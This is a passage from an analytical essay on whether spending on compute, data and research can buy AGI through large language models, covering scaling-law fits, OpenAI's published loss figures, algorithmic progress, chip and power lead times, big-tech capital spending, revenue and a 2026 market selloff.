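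AI companies use only part of their compute to pretrain larger models. The rest goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and answering customers' questions, and a growing part of the budget goes to people. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel describes companies hiring hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, from polishing Word documents to drafting securities filings. The experts write example answers and marking schemes, and the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel thinks more and better data of this kind is the main reason models have improved. If so, a company that bought only chips would miss much of the improvement.

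### From compute to loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, then trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that most people now use:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to their results. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss, which money can lower.

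Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted it badly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that small would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit is

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

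Training compute is roughly $6ND$ operations. To get the lowest loss from ten times the compute, a company should make the model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3.1 times as much data. That multiplies the reducible loss by

$$10^{-ab/(a+b)} = 10^{-0.178} \approx 0.66$$

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. With the original constants, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, the reduction is 30 per cent.

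| Training compute | Reducible loss left (2022 fit) | Reducible loss left (2024 fit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 66% |
| 100 times | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 35% | 29% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute under the original fit and 49 times as much under the corrected one, even though the two fits look similar.

Total loss falls much less. On the corrected fit, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to 1.92. If the first model cost $100 million, the second would cost $1 billion, and reaching a loss of 1.86 would cost $100 billion.

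This stage is still very reliable for a competent developer. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) cites OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the formula's constants depend on the data and the model's design, and the formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh data of the same quality.

### Why the law says nothing about AGI

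The scaling law could hold exactly and large language models could still be the wrong path to AGI, because the formula predicts how fast a model's loss approaches $E$ but not what a model at $E$ could do.

Patel thinks a model that reached the irreducible loss would be able to automate most cognitive work. In a 2023 essay, he gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would bring AGI by 2040. But he wrote most of the essay as a debate, and his imaginary sceptic reasonably objects that models already predict the next token better than people do, so they would have overtaken us long ago if predicting well were the same as being intelligent.

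It is hard to tell from a model's loss how useful it is, partly because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a model halves its loss on those tokens from 5 to 2.5. The average falls by only 0.00025, too little to notice on a chart, though the model might have become far more useful. A model could also lower its average by getting better at punctuation.

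Extrapolating from loss can go badly wrong, as it did for the sceptic. He suggested that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take $10^{35}$ operations. At the price above, that would cost about $140 quadrillion, more than a thousand years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models trained with a tiny fraction of that compute were producing new mathematics. He had assumed that writing a good paper requires predicting a paper-length text almost perfectly, and he had not accounted for what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could add.

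### OpenAI's loss figures

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how the loss of the strongest models was changing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its internal codebase. Loss ($L$) is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the true next token, so $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of those probabilities.

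| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token | What the model could do, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Begin to solve open mathematical problems |

A rise from 40 to 47 per cent sounds small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that produces groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the results suddenly came, and it concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A company can therefore forecast the loss a billion dollars will buy much better than it can forecast what the model will do.

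*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

The slower line is a little misleading because loss fell quickly at first and then barely changed. At 0.022 a year, loss would take nearly four years to fall by 0.08, but GPT-4 had already improved on GPT-3.5 by that much in 2023. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were almost three years apart.

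### How capabilities rose while loss barely moved

Capabilities kept improving in those three years. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch.

Companies were getting these gains from other kinds of spending. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that arrived within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on that kind of work, so the new spending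 may have improved models much less on the kinds of task that developers didn't train for.

Some of the gain may also have been a one-off. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, reinforcement learning compute had been growing quickly because it started small, and it had nearly caught up with pretraining compute. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Increasing its reinforcement learning budget a hundredfold would only roughly double its total spending, but another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50.

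The flat stretch doesn't prove that pretraining had stopped mattering, either. OpenAI says GPT-4's ability to reason step by step led it to develop reasoning models. On this account, the company spent money on pretraining before 2023 and was still discovering two years later what that pretraining had made possible.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement comes from outside pretraining. He compared reasoning models with public weights and the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. So about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. He isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models.

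#### Catching up or speeding up?

From outside, pretraining looked as if it had reached its limit during the flat stretch. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and OpenAI's figures show that its pretraining loss had indeed barely improved. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, which showed that pretraining had not reached a limit at that point. Raschka (2026), who had argued this the year before, thinks in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining had simply become boring, so people paid more attention to reinforcement learning.

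Another explanation, from the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around then as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless there is a better one.

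OpenAI gives a fairly similar account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI's help with the work. If that is right, the rate of 0.156 a year includes a good deal of catching up and may not last. The loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model that reached a loss of 0.76 in about September 2026.

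#### How far can we trust the chart?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

He also passes on a more specific worry. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and loss is an average per token. If the new method needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more of the text, so a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models improved during the flat stretch by more than the chart shows.

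Using one company's code as the test is another weakness. A developer that puts more code in its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. OpenAI says code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Evidence from elsewhere offers some reassurance. Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Microsoft presumably doesn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can get a low loss on this test without having seen the codebase. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says loss can forecast how strong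 a model will be after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

OpenAI's network itself improved during the months of the recent gains. The company measures loss without any tools attached, and it fell quickly in that period. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that many of the gains probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and checking software, and that nothing guaranteed that another trillion dollars would continue the trend. He is right that there is no guarantee, but the tools can't explain the fall in loss.

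#### From test scores to useful work

Even a real gain in capability may produce less useful work than the test scores suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks including only tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released as much. His result matters most for definitions of AGI based on jobs, because employers pay for finished work rather than for higher scores.

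### Did the money buy compute or better methods?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. That would show how much of the fall in loss came from spending more and how much came from algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same result with less compute).

We can't work this out from the loss figures alone, mainly because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. We can only guess that the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected scaling law applies to OpenAI's models. If it does, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 took about five times as much effective compute, counting both hardware and better methods, if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and about 125 times as much if it is 0.65. OpenAI says that as loss gets close to the irreducible loss, smaller falls will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

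*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. A company that never raised its training budget would get the effect of ten times the compute in a little over two years.

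But better methods and more compute are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of that period in small models and could explain less than a 100-fold gain, while Ho's estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute. So a good idea can be far more useful to a company with a large budget, and experiments on small models may not show how useful it is.

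The labour cost of faster training has been estimated for one small task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain made through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 compounded gains of 1 per cent, so the labour would have cost less than $1 million. Buying 33 times as much compute for a $100 million training run would cost $3.2 billion more.

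The comparison makes research look too good, because a trick that speeds up a tiny model may not speed up a large one. METR also stresses that its price estimate is very uncertain. The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A company that buys chips knows what it will get for its money, whereas one that funds research may get nothing for months. AI agents also achieved little for the money on this task. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

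METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI has become much more helpful since. It tentatively attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had about eleven weeks of data from inside the company and could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. The compute may still have been useful, even though its growth didn't cause the extra speed. The result may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can mark.

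According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, although that part would be the most useful for judging what more money could do.

Algorithmic progress also complicates Yampolskiy's claim. If LLMs are the right path, the price of AGI falls as methods improve, so the answer to "how much?" changes every year. For example, if AGI would cost $100 trillion with today's methods and that cost halved every eight months, it would fall to $1 trillion in about four and a half years. Several governments could consider paying that, though few could pay $100 trillion. The timeline would then depend on both how fast the price falls and how much anyone will pay.

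### Three expensive disappointments

Some companies have spent very large sums on large language models and got much less than they hoped for. Critics often cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Elon Musk's company xAI and a delayed model from Meta as evidence that the approach itself has failed.

#### GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 scored about 37 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model.

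The money spent on making GPT-4.5 larger did lower its loss, as the scaling law predicts. Mowshowitz observes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, and GPT-4.5 was about a year ahead of OpenAI's other models on that measure. It was a poor product because OpenAI had not yet paid for the reinforcement learning that made later models with a similar loss so much more capable. This counts against the claim that scale alone is enough for AGI, but hardly at all against the claim that LLMs with the usual improvements are enough.

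#### xAI and Meta

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus calls xAI's and Meta's efforts two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and says both failed. Meta's model was good but not great. Musk conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up", after most of its founders had left. Marcus concludes that pure scaling has failed and that the field should turn to world models and neurosymbolic AI.

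Musk's words fit another reading at least as well. He was describing a badly built company, and he didn't say he was giving up on LLMs. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now costs, and judges that the money isn't bringing three of them success. In Meta's case, it blames dysfunction and changes of leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic lead with the same basic approach as Meta and xAI, so the approach can't explain why some of these companies do so much better than others.

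Patel's debate includes an earlier argument of this kind about Google's Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored about the same. The sceptic takes this as a sign that scaling was running out. The believer replies that Google's methods had probably not caught up with OpenAI's. This is possible, because a company with five times the compute and a fifth of the efficiency has the same effective compute as its rival. Its extra spending would not give it a better model than its rival's, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

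But blaming management for every failure would make the LLM path impossible to refute, so we need evidence of bad management besides the bad result. Meta's changes of leadership are some evidence, as are the departure of xAI's founders and Musk's own admission. Marcus has a stronger case if he is arguing against the belief that anyone rich enough can buy AGI. Musk and Meta had enormous sums to spend, but they couldn't simply buy the know-how needed to turn compute into a leading model.

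Loss figures from either company, plotted against training compute, would help a lot to settle the question. If the loss was much higher than OpenAI or Anthropic would have got from the same compute, the company wasted its money in pretraining. If the loss was as low as theirs and the model was still mediocre, the problem must be in post-training or in the software around the model. Marcus's explanation would require a case in which a company did all three well and the money still bought no new capabilities.

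## What limits spending even on the right path?

Even if LLMs are the right path, a well-managed company still has to turn its money into chips, electricity, data and finished experiments. The limits argument is that $S(t)$, the most of these that anyone could assemble by date $t$, falls short of $R(t)$, the least that AGI requires. A shortage supports this argument only if money can't end it in time.

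Money ends some shortages almost at once. A company that needs a few hundred more chips, for example, can usually rent them within days. Other shortages take longer to fix because somebody first has to build a power station or a chip factory. Money hardly affects how much text people have written, or how long it takes to run experiments that must be done one after another.

### Chips, memory and power

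Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company must wait at each scale of investment. The figures date from 2025.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
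| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. A chip factory ordered at the end of 2026 will produce nothing until about 2031, so no amount of spending on new factories can raise $S(2028)$.

Companies can shorten the wait for a data centre. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though projects of that size usually take one to two years. But Epoch AI also cites Meta's much larger Hyperion site, which has a lead time of four to five years.

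A rich company can avoid the wait by outbidding others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. The deal got Anthropic chips quickly without adding to the world's supply. Such competition helped raise the hourly price of renting chips by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

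Higher prices also mean that some of the growth in spending buys nothing extra. According to 许 in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*, Amazon raised its planned 2026 capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) by $20 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become much more expensive. Microsoft had said in April that chip prices would add $25 billion to its own spending. Together, these increases are roughly a tenth of the two companies' planned spending this year.

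Microsoft had the money to spend the $175 billion it had planned, but *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that it cut the plan to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Electricity could become harder to get. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI alone would need the output of about ten more large power stations within two years. Large American stations have usually taken two to six years to build, so much of that power would have to come from stations that already exist or are already under construction.

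Data centres also need local consent, which a larger budget doesn't necessarily secure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AI shares fell in early November 2026 after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

### Human text

Under the corrected scaling law, ten times the training compute calls for about 3.1 times as much data. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the data has to roughly double each year. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens in 2026 would then need more than 400 trillion in 2031, but a larger training budget doesn't increase the amount of text people write.

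*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will run out of natural text in about 2029. That date could easily be wrong by several years, because it depends on how much poor writing developers will accept and how many times they can reuse the same text before it stops improving the model.

Developers can generate their own training text, as the K2 Team did on a large scale, so compute can partly substitute for data. But a model that rewrites an encyclopedia article in ten ways produces more training text without adding any facts. The case for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, where software can reject the mistakes.

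The other reply is that reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the answers, rather than more text. Companies already pay experts to write the tasks. But *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that this training may mostly bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If that is right, reinforcement learning makes better use of the pretraining text but doesn't replace it.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply during 2026, which suggests that the shortage of text had not yet become serious, at least for code. Better methods could also reduce how much text a model needs, which makes a shortage less of an obstacle to AGI.

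### Experiments that must wait for each other

Suppose a team wants to compare 600 versions of a training method. Each trial takes one machine one day, and no trial depends on another. Ten machines finish in 60 days and twenty finish in 30, so doubling the budget halves the wait.

Now suppose the team has six ten-day experiments and needs the result of each to design the next. These also take 60 days, and they still take 60 with twice as many machines.

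Most projects contain some work of each kind. If a project has $s$ days of work that must happen in order and $p$ days that the team can divide among machines, then with $m$ times as many machines it takes

$$T(m) = s + \frac{p}{m}$$

If $s$ is 20 days and $p$ is 40, doubling the machines cuts the time from 60 days to 40. Using ten times as many cuts it to 24, and no number of machines gets it below 20.

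Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Training an AI model has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to shorten each one.

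This matters a great deal if AI takes over AI research. Companies could then run millions of artificial researchers, and many forecasts assume that progress would speed up accordingly. Trammell objects that a second research team adds nothing new if it has the same idea as the first, whereas a second factory doubles the number of robots made. The artificial researchers would have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Most of the sub-agents in Anthropic's August proof contributed no core ideas.

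The outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of artificial researchers grows, progress could explode as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which is more likely. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

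Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers also named two possible bottlenecks, the wait for experiments and the compute needed for large ones. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some new methods work only at a large scale. METR found no such bottleneck at Anthropic, though, so this limit may still be some way off.

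### Why spending can't keep growing this fast

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to their October guidance. That is about double the 2025 total of $359 billion, a Bloomberg count cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Growth over a longer period has been a little slower, at 70 per cent a year for these four and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

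The table projects $730 billion forward, growing by 70 per cent a year. It assumes world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 4% |
| 2032 | $17.6 trillion | 11% |
| 2035 | $87 trillion | 47% |
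| 2037 | $250 trillion | 122% |

By 2030 the four would be spending more than all American businesses recently spent on offices, factories, machinery and software, which Axios put at an annual rate of $4.3 trillion. By 2037 they would be spending more than the world produces. Their spending growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster.

Analysts expect spending growth to slow soon. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of about 37 per cent. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus that capital spending by the big cloud companies will stay at about 3 per cent of US GDP from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 per cent in 2025. Spending would then grow only as fast as the economy. That share is more than twice the telecoms boom's peak of 1.2 per cent in 2000, but less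 than half the housing boom's 6.6 per cent in 2005.

#### What happens to compute

The leading developers can keep growing for a while after total spending slows, because others use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI was roughly quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled. If the two companies started with a fifth of the total and kept up that pace, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's total, and the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute.

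If spending grows more slowly, compute will grow markedly more slowly too, but it can still grow a lot. Suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, so that year's spending bought 2 units. Spending then stays flat, but a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year, as it has in the past. The next three years add 2.6, 3.4 and 4.4 units. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

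### How much later would AGI come?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate the delay in AI progress that slower compute growth would cause. They measured progress by METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts.

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, so the rate of improvement depends on compute for experiments.

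If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate $g_C$, then in the long run the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, $\lambda$ is how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

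The researchers applied this to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it has to happen in the slow years.

The researchers tested part of the model on two families of LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the LLMs differ in compute but use the same methods. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest LLMs. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

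A bigger doubt is whether compute for experiments is what limits research. The model assumes it is, so extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI labour does help, though it doesn't quite refute the model, because Anthropic may also have used more compute for experiments. If AI labour can replace some of the missing compute, the delay would be shorter than seven years.

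Progress has been faster than the 2025 trend, and a slowdown that starts in 2028 can't delay a milestone AI reaches in 2027. This is why *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that AI will either start to accelerate its own development by about 2030 or probably slow down considerably. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, pretraining compute would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

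But forecasts of an imminent slowdown have a mixed record. Epoch AI started from a trend in which OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, and expected longer waits to delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. In 2026 Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would triple its spending on compute that year, to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that growth could continue until 2030, and listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

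### Gains that cost money at every use

Companies can also improve answers by letting a model reason for longer. Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this is much harder to pay for than better training. In his comparison, the first reasoning models cost only about 1 per cent more to train than the models they came from, but much of their improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a better model. Spread over a billion answers, that adds 10 cents to the cost of each, and over 100 billion it adds a tenth of a cent. If the company instead raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30, it pays the extra 29 cents for every answer, however many customers it has.

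Ord also found that more reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for longer reasoning. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much reasoning raised scores from about 20 to 80 per cent, while OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning for the same gain. He concluded that companies had nearly exhausted the cheap gains from reinforcement learning, and that future progress would depend more on the computation used when models run.

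His conclusion looks less secure now, because he thought the scaling of pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen quickly since. Models also get cheaper to run. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it did that every year, it would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about 18 months.

The point also matters less for research than for everyday work. Someone would have to pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only once, and a company that discovers a better training method can use it in every later model. But an AI accountant has to do new reasoning for each client. A system that reasoned well enough but cost too much would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which includes a limit on cost.

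### Does the revenue cover the spending?

It is tempting to set $730 billion of capital spending against a year's AI revenue, but the assets last for several years. Google says about 65 per cent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with a useful life of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the same split applied to all four companies, and data centres lasted 20 years, the annual cost of one year's spending would be

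$$\frac{0.65\times 730}{6} + \frac{0.35\times 730}{20} \approx \$92\text{ billion}$$

That leaves out electricity, staff and interest, and each further year of spending adds more costs. Some of the money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

According to 许, AI services in mid-2026 were generating annualized revenue of $37 billion at Microsoft's cloud business and more than $25 billion at Amazon's. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and reportedly approached $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI. Adding these figures would count some dollars twice, because Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Revenue is evidently well below what the companies will need if they keep building at this rate, but it is growing faster than their spending.

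Until revenue catches up with spending, someone has to finance the difference. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cited a projection that the spending of the five big cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations around the third quarter of 2026. Their spending did exceed that cash in the first nine months of the year, by $556.9 billion to $542.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Over the same period, they cut share buybacks by 83 per cent and issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The companies remain profitable and could spend less if they had to, but their growth now depends partly on whether investors will lend to them.

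#### What revenue says about the path

Revenue shows that people find a product useful. A critic who expects LLMs to become excellent office tools but never AGI would also expect them to earn a lot, so high revenue does little to change $q$, though it makes a larger $S(t)$ affordable.

The connection is closer if AGI means doing most paid work. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* uses revenue to gauge how much remote work has been automated, and forecasts that the growth rate will fall by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. Workers earn roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. Anthropic's $45 billion in revenue would have to double about ten times to reach $46 trillion. That would take three years at its 2025 growth rate of tenfold a year, but about 24 years if each doubling took $1/0.7$ times as long as the one before.

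Contrary to that assumption, Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in early 2026, but it can't continue at that rate for long. Revenue is an imperfect measure of automation, because an AI that did all the world's work at a tenth of the present cost would bring in only a tenth of what workers are paid now.

### What would a collapse in investment change?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 47.5 per cent of its value between 6 October and 20 November. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 per cent and the broader S&P 500 11.6 per cent. Nvidia then gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in a day when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, but lost much of that gain over the next two days.

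A collapse in investment would slow progress even if LLMs are the right path, because companies would have less money. It might also be evidence that LLMs are the wrong path, if investors had noticed something that others had missed.

We can separate these effects using the believer from the earlier example, who puts $q$ at 70 per cent. Suppose a collapse would lower $F_1$ from 60 to 45 per cent, and that its probability is 35 per cent if LLMs are the right path and 50 per cent if they are not. Seeing a collapse would then lower the believer's $q$ to about 62 per cent.

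| What the believer takes into account | AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|
| No collapse | 46.5% |
| Less money only | 36% |
| Evidence about the path only | 43% |
| Both | 34% |

With these invented numbers, losing the money matters more than the evidence the collapse provides about $q$. If a collapse were equally likely on either path, it would provide no evidence about $q$ but would still slow progress.

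The November fall had several causes that have little to do with whether large language models are the right path. Voters had backed limits on data centres, and Huang had resigned on 12 November. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* also mentions new tariffs, rising interest rates, restrictions on sales to China and doubts about whether data centres will pay off. Only those doubts bear on the path, and they are mostly about profit. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so investors were very unlikely to be reacting to a lack of technical progress.

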